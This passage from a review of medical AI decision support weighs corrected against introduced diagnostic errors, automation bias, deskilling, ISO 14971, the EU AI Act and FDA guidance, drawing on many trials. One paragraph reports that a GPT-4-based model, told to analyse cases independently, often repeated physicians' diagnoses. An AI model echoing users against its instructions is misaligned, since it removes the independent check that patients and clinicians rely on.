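Examining the interval cancers one by one would not fully solve this problem, because many of them are invisible on the earlier mammogram or grow after it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. At that rate, about 25 of the 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group would have been visible. A radiologist might have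 overlooked some of those with or without AI. Only the ones that a radiologist suspected and then dismissed because of the AI would be reversals.

Researchers could count some reversals directly with a different screening design. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Researchers can compare the independent readings with the meeting's decision. Because the two radiologists don't see the AI's result, the absence of an AI mark can't reassure them during their readings.

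Results from routine screening are similar to MASAI's. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a German study of 463,094 women detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and about the same share of women were recalled for tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain.

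Evidence on language models in patient care is less favourable, but it also suggests that under-reliance is the larger problem. AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o, checked clinicians' notes in a network of Kenyan primary care clinics. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer there, heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining an infant and credited the tool with helping to catch a heart defect. Njeri said the child would have gone home without it.

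Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI decision support tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnoses appropriate when officers had used the tool.

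The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If all 42 had replaced sound decisions, about 4% of the serious alerts would have introduced an error. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which involved good advice. In most of these, the officer had presumably ignored the advice or followed only part of it.

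### The argument for less supervision

If a system is usually right, a physician supervising it has few errors to catch and many correct answers to overrule by mistake. Suppose the system is right in 95 of 100 cases. If the physician corrects three of its five errors but wrongly overrules four of its 95 correct answers, accuracy falls from 95% to 94%.

In the lung pathology trial, the pathologists' final diagnoses corrected 26 of the AI's errors but were wrong in 344 cases where its prediction was right. The pathologists were right 91.7% of the time with AI, but would have been right 97.7% of the time if they had accepted every prediction.

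In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to much of medicine. They believe language models already match or outperform physicians at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because models are improving while physicians who rely on them may lose skill. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having physicians correct it is likely to make care worse.

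epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of the article for clinicians, notes that Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. It also points out that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. Those interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but the lung trial and the nephrology trial show the same pattern independently. The nephrology trial is especially relevant because participants saw GPT-5's prepared suggestions, so their questions to the model cannot explain why they did worse than it did.

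One reply is that real patients are more complicated than test cases. *Beyond autonomy* points out that when AMIE, a Google system, outperformed primary care physicians on most measures of a diagnostic conversation, it did so by text, with unlimited time and no real patients. A physician in a clinic may notice that a patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest, or that the notes are wrong.

Supervision could be justified even when the system is better on average, if physicians do better on unusual cases. Suppose that in 90 ordinary cases the system is right 98% of the time and the physician 85%, but in ten unusual ones the system is right 50% of the time and the physician 75%. The system alone would get about 93 of the 100 cases right. If the physician decided only the unusual ones, the total would be almost 96. This works only if someone can recognise the unusual cases beforehand, and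 it supports dividing the work rather than having a physician approve every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the studies could explain this.

Physicians are a poor check on a system if they tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the system, as the lung pathologists did. But a single system can also repeat one mistake across thousands of patients. Because individual physicians tend to make different mistakes, their independent judgements could help to expose it.

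The errors prevented do not always outnumber those introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals adopted to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who used it had not recognised how poor it was because each saw only a few alerts at a time. Regular audits against patients' eventual diagnoses would find such faults more reliably than asking each clinician to stay alert.

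Accountability is a reason to keep physicians involved even if the system is more accurate than they are. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, says that "physicians have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. Current liability and payment rules are also based on the assumption that a clinician is responsible. These are good reasons to have someone answer for the system's decisions, but that person could set its limits and audit its results without overruling it case by case. Requiring a physician who is less accurate than the system to sign every answer may provide accountability but lead to more wrong diagnoses.

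### Fewer errors, each harder to catch

As systems improve, clinicians will probably reverse fewer correct diagnoses overall, even if they become more likely to accept each wrong answer. The rate of introduced errors is h = c × w × s, where c is the share of cases the clinician first gets right, w is the system's error rate on those cases, and s is the chance that the clinician adopts the error. A large fall in w can therefore outweigh a rise in s. The table gives an invented example in which the clinician's first answer is right in 800 of 1,000 cases.

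| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| System wrong when the clinician is first right (w) | 10% | 2% |
| Clinician adopts the error (s) | 30% | 60% |
| Correct diagnoses reversed, per 1,000 cases | 24 | About 10 |
| Correct diagnoses kept despite wrong advice, per 1,000 cases | 56 | About 6 |

The clinician is twice as likely to accept a wrong answer from the newer system, but reverses fewer than half as many correct diagnoses. Greater trust can offset only a limited improvement in accuracy, because s can rise from 30% to at most 100%, a factor of about 3.3. If w falls by a larger factor and c stays the same, reversals become rarer even if the clinician accepts every answer the system gives.

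There are two reasons to expect the remaining errors to be harder to catch. Clinicians who rarely see a system fail have less reason to check it, and the errors that are left after a system improves may be on cases that clinicians also find hard. However, existing studies do not clearly show that s rises with accuracy. The lung pathologists gave up correct answers about as readily as Goddard's GPs, even though their AI was wrong far less often. The two tasks were too different for this comparison to settle the question.

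### How fading skill would change the balance

All these comparisons assume the clinician's unaided skill stays the same. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail, suggests it may not. Nineteen experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres began using AI that points out possible polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before and after its introduction.

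Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

Loss of skill is one plausible explanation. But the study was not randomised, and the patients who had colonoscopies without AI after its introduction may have differed from those who had them before. The endoscopists may also have been less careful when they knew they were working without AI, a habit they might be able to correct quickly. Three months is too short to establish whether the decline lasts.

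AI can still increase detection overall if endoscopists use it often enough. In two randomised trials, it raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If those gains and the 6-point loss in procedures without AI applied to the same endoscopists, total detection would rise as long as they used AI in more than roughly 30% to 40% of procedures. Patients examined without it would still be worse off, and the extra adenomas found in the trial with the larger gain were mostly small.

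Fading skill would also make a system look better than it is. Suppose physicians are right 80% of the time alone and 90% with AI. After several years of relying on it, they are right 70% of the time alone and 88% with it. A new trial would show the benefit of AI growing from 10 points to 18, although patients were getting worse diagnoses than when the system was introduced. Reversals might also become rarer, because physicians would have fewer correct first answers to give up. A hospital would need to measure its physicians' unaided accuracy before adopting the system and again afterwards to detect this loss of skill.

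## When is a small rate of introduced errors still unacceptable?

A missed heart attack and a needless blood test count equally in an error rate. A tool can make clinicians more accurate and still leave patients worse off, if the errors it introduces do more harm than the ones it prevents.

As before, g is the rate of corrected errors per case and h the rate of introduced errors. Let B be the average benefit of a correction, measured as the harm the patient avoids, and H the average harm of a reversal. Then:

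net benefit per consultation = g × B − h × H

The tool does net good only if this figure is above zero, which means that:

H / B < g / h

Friedman and colleagues found that the early diagnostic programs led to corrections in 12% of cases and reversals in 6%. At those rates, the programs would have harmed patients overall if the average reversal did more than twice as much harm as the average correction prevented. If it did three times as much, for example, they would have done net harm while raising accuracy by six percentage points. The table gives this limit for other experiments.

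| Experiment | Corrected (g) | Introduced (h) | Limit on H / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, diagnosis programs | 12.0% | 6.0% | 2.0 |
| Goddard, prescribing advice | 13.1% | 5.2% | 2.5 |
| *Stuck on Suggestions*, tumour cells | 5.2% | 6.8% | 0.8 |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 9.1% | 0.2% | 40 |

These limits are rough. Even if all of Friedman and colleagues' cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval for their limit would run from about 1.6 to 2.5. Each limit also applies only to a particular system at a particular error rate. If Goddard's system had been wrong 5% of the time instead of 30%, and the GPs had responded in the same way, its limit would have been about 20.

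### When the introduced errors are the serious ones

Suppose an emergency department tries a tool on 1,000 difficult cases of chest pain. The doctors can err in two ways, by admitting a patient who does not need to be admitted or by sending home a patient who is having a heart attack. The figures are invented, but the totals match the 12% and 6% above.

| | Unnecessary admissions | Missed heart attacks | All errors |
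|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected after advice | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Introduced after advice | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Net change | 90 fewer | 30 more | 60 fewer |

The department makes 60 fewer errors overall, with 90 fewer unnecessary admissions but 30 more missed heart attacks. The tool does net good only if missing a heart attack is less than three times as bad as admitting someone needlessly, and hardly anyone would accept that. If a missed heart attack is ten times as bad, the average correction prevents as much harm as 1.75 unnecessary admissions would cause, while the average reversal causes as much harm as 7. The average reversal therefore does four times as much harm as the average correction prevents, which is twice the limit.

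Doctors' own habits give a clue to the right weight. Suppose a doctor admits anyone whose chance of a heart attack is at least p. At exactly that chance, the expected harm of sending the patient home equals the expected harm of admitting them, so:

harm of a miss / harm of a needless admission = (1 − p) / p

A doctor who admits patients once their chance of a heart attack reaches 2% is treating a missed heart attack as 49 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Fear of lawsuits may lower that threshold, in which case this ratio overstates how much worse the miss is for the patient.

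A real test has produced a pattern similar to the one in the table. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, when readers used the AI on mammograms it got wrong, they cleared more healthy women but found far fewer cancers than they did without it. In the Swedish screening trial, however, AI-supported reading found more cancers and cleared the same share of healthy women. The balance therefore has to be worked out separately for each tool and use.

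Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a small rate of introduced errors is acceptable. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, illustrates this with software that looks for plasma cells in bone marrow, which doctors count to diagnose the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Missing disease matters most in screening, but a doctor confirming an existing suspicion may weigh missed disease against false alarms differently, and standard performance scores don't reflect that difference. A false alarm isn't always the milder error. In Gitau's example, the software reports a cell as a plasma cell at 52% confidence, and that report may influence whether a patient starts chemotherapy.

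### One million consultations

At Friedman and colleagues' rates, one million consultations would produce 120,000 corrections and 60,000 reversals. These totals cannot be used to predict results in routine care, because the researchers chose difficult cases.

The limit on H / B depends heavily on how often the software's advice is wrong, as an invented example of routine care shows. Suppose clinicians are right at first in 950,000 of the million consultations. If the advice is wrong in 1% of those and clinicians adopt the error a third of the time, there are about 3,200 reversals. In the other 50,000, suppose the advice is right 60% of the time and clinicians accept that correct advice half the time, which gives 15,000 corrections. The limit on H / B is then 4.7. If the advice were wrong in 4% of the 950,000, there would be about 12,700 reversals and the limit would fall to 1.2.

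Using a tool in more consultations doesn't by itself change the test, because corrections and reversals increase in the same proportion. Scale does matter for harms too rare to appear in a trial, because a trial large enough to show that a tool improves average accuracy can be far too small to rule out a rare disaster. If a trial of 1,000 consultations contains no fatal reversals, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval), or about 3,000 deaths in a million consultations.

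### Reasons to count introduced errors more heavily

H already includes irreversible harm, so irreversibility is a separate objection only when nobody knows H or h well, because withdrawing a tool doesn't undo the injuries it caused. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) give a warning from the early history of X-rays. Doctors came to believe that an enlarged thymus, a gland in the chest, was blocking infants' airways and causing sudden deaths. They had learned its normal size by dissecting infants from poor families, whose thymuses had shrunk from disease and malnutrition. Because of this mistake, they irradiated the thymuses of thousands of patients, greatly raising their risk of thyroid and breast cancer.

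The episode is a good argument for testing a medical technology before using it widely. Because the doctors made the mistake without computer advice, it is not evidence that such advice is especially dangerous.

A second objection concerns who is harmed. A patient whose doctor reversed a correct diagnosis would have received the right treatment if the hospital had never bought the tool. A patient whose doctor was wrong from the start can't say that. Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent an equal one, and the test can include this view by giving harm from reversals an extra weight, k:

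k × H / B < g / h

If reversals and corrections are equally serious, anyone who sets k above 2 should reject Friedman and colleagues' programs. Rejecting the AI in the lung pathology trial would require a k above 40.

The usual defence of a small rate of introduced errors is that nobody knows in advance which patients will be harmed. Before the consultation, each patient may therefore prefer a doctor who uses the tool, just as people accept a vaccine that very rarely causes a serious reaction. This argument works well if all patients face similar odds, but less well if doctors can tell in advance which cases are straightforward. If doctors diagnose a textbook case correctly 99% of the time, advice can correct at most 1% of their diagnoses but could reverse any of the rest. In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, family doctors did somewhat worse with AI on the easiest quarter of cases, though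 chance may have exaggerated the loss. Patients with straightforward symptoms could reasonably object to a tool that almost entirely benefits other people.

A small error rate can also be unacceptable because many hospitals may use the same system. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes an algorithm for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The algorithm classed patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care, where treatment improved their survival. A fault like this misleads clinicians in the same direction wherever the software is installed.

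Relying on the same software also makes second opinions less useful. Suppose two radiologists at different hospitals each miss 10% of fractures of a rare kind. If their mistakes are independent, a patient with such a fracture who sees both has a 1% chance of being missed twice. If they both miss fractures only when they follow the same faulty software, the chance is 10%. However, a manufacturer that discovers the fault can correct it everywhere with one update, which is easier than changing a bad habit shared by a thousand doctors.

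The errors may also fall mainly on particular groups. Software learns less about people who rarely appear in its training data, and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* warns that errors may be far more common among ethnic minorities, women and people with disabilities. For example, programs that detect skin cancer may work less well on darker skin. A low average error rate can completely hide this difference.

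| Group | Patients | Corrected | Introduced | Limit on H / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 114 | 40 | 2.9 |
| Minority | 100 | 6 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 120 | 60 | 2.0 |

The tool looks acceptable overall if the two kinds of error are equally serious, but the minority would be better off without it. The same can happen to patients with a particular type of disease. Gitau describes how software could do well on typical plasma cells but fail on a variant most common in aggressive myeloma, where correct classification matters most for treatment. Judging whether a tool is unfair, however, requires comparing each group's results with and without it. Clinicians may already be diagnosing minority patients badly, so a tool that works less well for these patients than for others could still help them.

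Finally, reversals are hard to detect because a medical record usually contains the diagnosis the doctor settled on and seldom the one they dropped. The Swedish ECG study could not count reversals for this reason. Corrections are just as hard to detect, so the lack of records doesn't prove that a tool is doing harm. But a hospital can't calculate g or h from its ordinary records, so a harmful tool may stay in use for longer.

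The missing trace also makes it harder for an injured patient to get compensation, because negligence law requires proof that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the injury. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* argues that clinicians who over-rely on a system they rightly believe to be better than themselves are usually not negligent, so the patient might receive nothing from them. It proposes a scheme like New Zealand's, which since 2005 has paid for unexpected treatment injuries without requiring proof of medical error. Compensation does not make a reversal less harmful, but it keeps the financial burden from falling entirely on the few patients injured by a tool that benefits many. The 2005 reforms also made New Zealand's scheme more expensive.

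### The case for accepting some introduced errors

Refusing a tool also harms patients. Suppose a tool would correct a wrong diagnosis in 12% of cases and reverse a correct one in 6%. For every 1,000 patients, a hospital that refuses it spares 60 from a new error but leaves 120 with wrong diagnoses that the tool would have corrected. If the errors are equally serious, refusal does more harm than good. Those 120 patients are harder to picture because refusing the tool doesn't change their care.

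Suppose the hospital had always used the tool and a manager proposed switching it off. Doctors would object that this would bring back 120 errors to get rid of 60. If switching it off would be wrong, it is hard to see why a hospital without the tool would be right to decline it, unless causing harm is much worse than allowing it.

Supporters can also point out that medicine has never required perfect advice. Gaube and colleagues' experiment showed that a wrong opinion from a colleague also misleads doctors, yet no hospital would ban second opinions for that reason. Established methods of diagnosis fail too. In the Swedish screening trial, standard reading by two radiologists found only 74% of the cancers, although many of the others may not have been visible. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* predicts that hospitals will adopt AI systems once they make fewer errors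 than clinicians, "not when they are perfect".

There is also evidence of benefit outside simulated cases. Janhonen and colleagues, who mostly discuss the dangers of over-reliance, cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both the process of care and patients' outcomes. This is a good reason to reject the idea that any introduced error disqualifies a tool, but a much weaker reason to adopt a particular one, because some systems can do harm even when the average effect is good.

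### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about facts. A critic who expects reversals to be mostly missed cancers and a supporter who expects them to be mostly needless scans will reach opposite conclusions from the same g and h. Better data on severity could settle that part of the disagreement. If the ratio were as high as the lung trial's, the two would probably agree about the tool even if they disagreed about ethics. If it were near two, modest differences in H or k would determine whether the tool is acceptable.

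Supporters may also tend to compare the tool with having no tool, while critics compare it with a more careful way of using it. Suppose a change in how doctors receive the advice would reduce corrections from 120 to 110 but reversals from 60 to 30. If all errors are equally serious, the net gain would rise from 60 to 80. The original design is still better than no tool, but half of its reversals were avoidable, and a hospital that knew this would find them hard to defend. An introduced error can therefore be unacceptable even when the tool is acceptable overall.

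People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Those who place it on the manufacturer will keep a tool out of use until trials have measured how often it causes serious reversals. Those who think delay needs equal justification will adopt the tool once it probably does more good than harm, and monitor it for problems. Waiting makes more sense when current care is already good and a mistake would be permanent. Early adoption makes more sense where patients have little access to a skilled doctor, because there are more existing errors for the tool to correct.

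Some critics would object even if the software prevented more errors than it introduced. Janhonen and colleagues distinguish decision support from "decision substitution", in which the software is so complex that no clinician could assess its reasons in the time available. They argue that when a vendor sells such a tool as support, no one can say who is responsible for the decision. A supporter of the software could accept this and conclude that someone should openly take responsibility for its decisions, but Janhonen and colleagues want clinicians to keep control.

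### Benefit and risk under ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard that medical device manufacturers use to manage risk, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, so counting errors is not enough to measure it.

The manufacturer first sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies what could go wrong, including through predictable misuse, and estimates the probability and severity of each resulting harm. If a risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer must reduce it, preferably by changing the design, otherwise by adding protective measures, and as a last resort by giving users warnings or training. If the remaining risk is still too high and reducing it further is impracticable, the manufacturer may show that the medical benefits outweigh it. It must also judge all the remaining risks together and keep collecting information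 after the product goes on sale.

An annex to the standard suggests splitting the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. In a reversal, the hazardous situation is that a wrong diagnosis has replaced a patient's correct one, so the first chance is h. The second is the chance that the wrong diagnosis injures the patient before anyone corrects it. A manufacturer that measured only how often its software was wrong would not know h, because h also depends on the chance that a clinician adopts the error.

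Unlike the test above, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to assess each risk individually before they assess the total. A manufacturer would have to ask whether 40 missed heart attacks were acceptable, and whether it could prevent them, before weighing them against 110 avoided admissions. But the standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so two manufacturers could follow every step and reach different answers about the same rate of reversals.

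### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses over-reliance. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14* page, as of July 2026). Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output and override it. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because EU law requires an outside body to assess it as a medical device before sale.

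Knowing about a bias doesn't always prevent it. Planted errors still misled the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial after 20 hours of training. Article 14 sets no maximum rate of reversals and doesn't tell a provider how to demonstrate that oversight works. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's explicit mention of the bias. One difficulty is that both the provider, who designs the screen, and the hospital, which sets doctors' daily caseloads, contribute to over-reliance.

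Article 14 will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2027. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market by August 2028 will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital could therefore keep using an older diagnostic system for years without Article 14 ever covering it. The ordinary rules on medical devices apply in the meantime.

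The date or the duties could change again. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement from the association of bodies that assess medical devices, confirms that the AI Act's requirements will apply to these devices directly. But the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU (2026).

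### Time to check the advice under FDA guidance

In the US, software's exemption from regulation as a device depends partly on whether a clinician can independently review its advice, which is the last of four criteria. The FDA issued the current version of its guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing one from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may meet the criteria in ways other than those it describes.

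To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used, how well it performed, and in which groups its performance was untested or varied widely. The output should also show what is unknown about the individual patient, such as a missing test result.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion, as noted earlier. FDA cites a 2004 engineering paper on time-critical systems to support its view that urgency increases automation bias, but the medical evidence for this is limited. A stronger reason for the rule is that a wrong diagnosis in an emergency may do permanent damage before anyone can correct it.

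According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2026 version moved this restriction from the third criterion to the fourth without changing FDA's overall approach. FDA still has not defined "time critical", but its examples give some idea of what qualifies. The software in the left-hand column would also have to meet the other criteria.

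| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA would regulate as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends how to manage chronic low back pain | Recommends how to manage acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |

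The current guidance is also lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation. Such software would normally fail the third criterion, because FDA treats a specific output as directing the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. But FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate, so a program may name one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. A program that gives a wrong diagnosis a high probability, however, will also rate the right one as highly improbable. It is unclear whether requiring a list would be safer. Fellows reading ECGs did badly with a single wrong suggestion, but radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed GPT-4's errors more often when it gave them five diagnoses.

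When FDA regulates software as a device, the manufacturer often must show it evidence before selling the software. This does not mean that FDA has found the software too dangerous to use. Exempt software needs no such review, so nobody has to estimate how many correct diagnoses it will reverse. The exemption is reasonable if clinicians who can check the advice usually do so. But the students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment often followed false alerts that they could easily have checked.

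## Which safeguards reduce the harm, and by how much?

A safeguard should lower s, the chance that a clinician gives up a correct answer after wrong advice, without much lowering t, the chance that a clinician who is wrong accepts a correction.

Even a small fall in t can add more errors than a safeguard prevents, because the AI usually has more chances to correct a clinician than to mislead one. In the lung pathology trial, the AI was right in 797 readings where the pathologist had been wrong, and wrong in only 34 where the pathologist had been right. A safeguard that prevented all 12 reversals would still have increased total errors if it had lowered acceptance of right advice by more than about 1.5 percentage points. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the corresponding numbers were 171 and 48, so a one-point fall in t would have cancelled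 the benefit of a fall of about 3.6 points in s.

### Explanations

An explanation gives the clinician something to check. If a system diagnoses pneumonia and highlights an irrelevant part of the X-ray, a doctor who looks there should realise that something has gone wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues tested AI predictions with and without explanations in a 2023 JAMA study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians from 13 US states used short case descriptions and chest X-rays to judge whether hospital patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Ordinary AI predictions raised their accuracy to 75.9%, or 77.4% with explanations. Deliberately biased predictions lowered it to 61.7%. Adding explanations to the biased predictions raised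 accuracy to 63.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The explanations did not make useful advice less effective, but they restored only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many may not have known what to look for.

A later experiment, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, compared several kinds of explanation. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports results for 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. Each layperson tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, starting either alone or with an AI that was right about ten of them. The table shows how the AI changed their accuracy.

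| What people saw with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| A heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| A language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

In every row, the loss is 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain. Written explanations increased both the gain and the loss, which suggests that they made the AI more persuasive without helping people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy still rose most with written explanations, because the AI was usually right. At these rates, written explanations would give higher accuracy than a bare answer whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

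The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, even when it came with a fluent explanation. But they had few correct answers to lose, since only 11.5% of their first-choice diagnoses were right without AI. If their unaided accuracy was about the same on the cases with wrong advice, giving up a third of their correct answers would have lowered it by only four percentage points. So although the result is good evidence that wrong advice did little damage in this test, it is weak evidence that physicians keep a correct diagnosis when a system contradicts it.

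Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone. They gained about eight points less with a language model's explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes one in which AI raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the areas behind its predictions raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 participants were significantly more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone. Both results combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong,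 so higher accuracy in one group could hide lower accuracy in the other. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

The most promising format for advice is reasoning that a specialist can check step by step. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists shown this kind of reasoning gave GPT-4's diagnosis 91% to 94% of the time when it was right. Compared with a diagnosis alone, the reasoning did not make them less likely to follow wrong advice, so its main benefit may have been to make right advice more convincing.

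### Answering before seeing the advice

A clinician who makes a diagnosis before seeing the system's has an independent opinion to compare with it. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the AI's answer either before or after giving their own. They classed a participant as deferential if that person was right only on cases where the AI was right. Among physicians who received a language model's explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first.

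This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each of the experiment's eight groups had only about 19 physicians, so a 19-point difference amounts to about four people. The measure also counts physicians as deferential if they failed on every case the AI got wrong, even if they ignored the AI and made different mistakes, which must have been common with such difficult photographs. Xu and colleagues report worse outcomes when wrong advice came first, but the order made no significant difference to final accuracy over all cases, for physicians or laypeople.

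Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether it matters when physicians consult an AI model, using 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the model from the start of each case. The other first worked alone with ordinary references, then gave the model their answers and received its opinion and a comparison with their own.

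| Measure | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reasoning score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Answering first therefore seems to have made physicians accept less of the model's useful advice. It also took 57 seconds more per case, or 92 seconds excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

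The model alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so deferring to it was usually a good policy in this trial. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the model's advice, so they could not test how well answering before or after seeing its opinion protected physicians against wrong advice. Physicians who answered first probably still reversed some correct diagnoses, since their scores for diagnosis and next steps fell after they saw the model's opinion in 12 cases and rose in 52.

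When the physician answered first, this also affected the model. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it often repeated them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where the model went first. A hospital could prevent this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

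Asking clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the system's advice makes most sense when the system is no more accurate than they are, or when nobody has measured its accuracy in that hospital. When the system is clearly more accurate, this safeguard may prevent more corrections of wrong diagnoses than reversals of correct ones.

### Warning signals

A safeguard that worked only on wrong advice would avoid this trade-off. Qazi and colleagues tried to build one for their 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. The safeguard combined the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it can be wrong, with a traffic light and numerical rating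 for each recommendation.

According to the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average rating determined the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three ratings were 100%.

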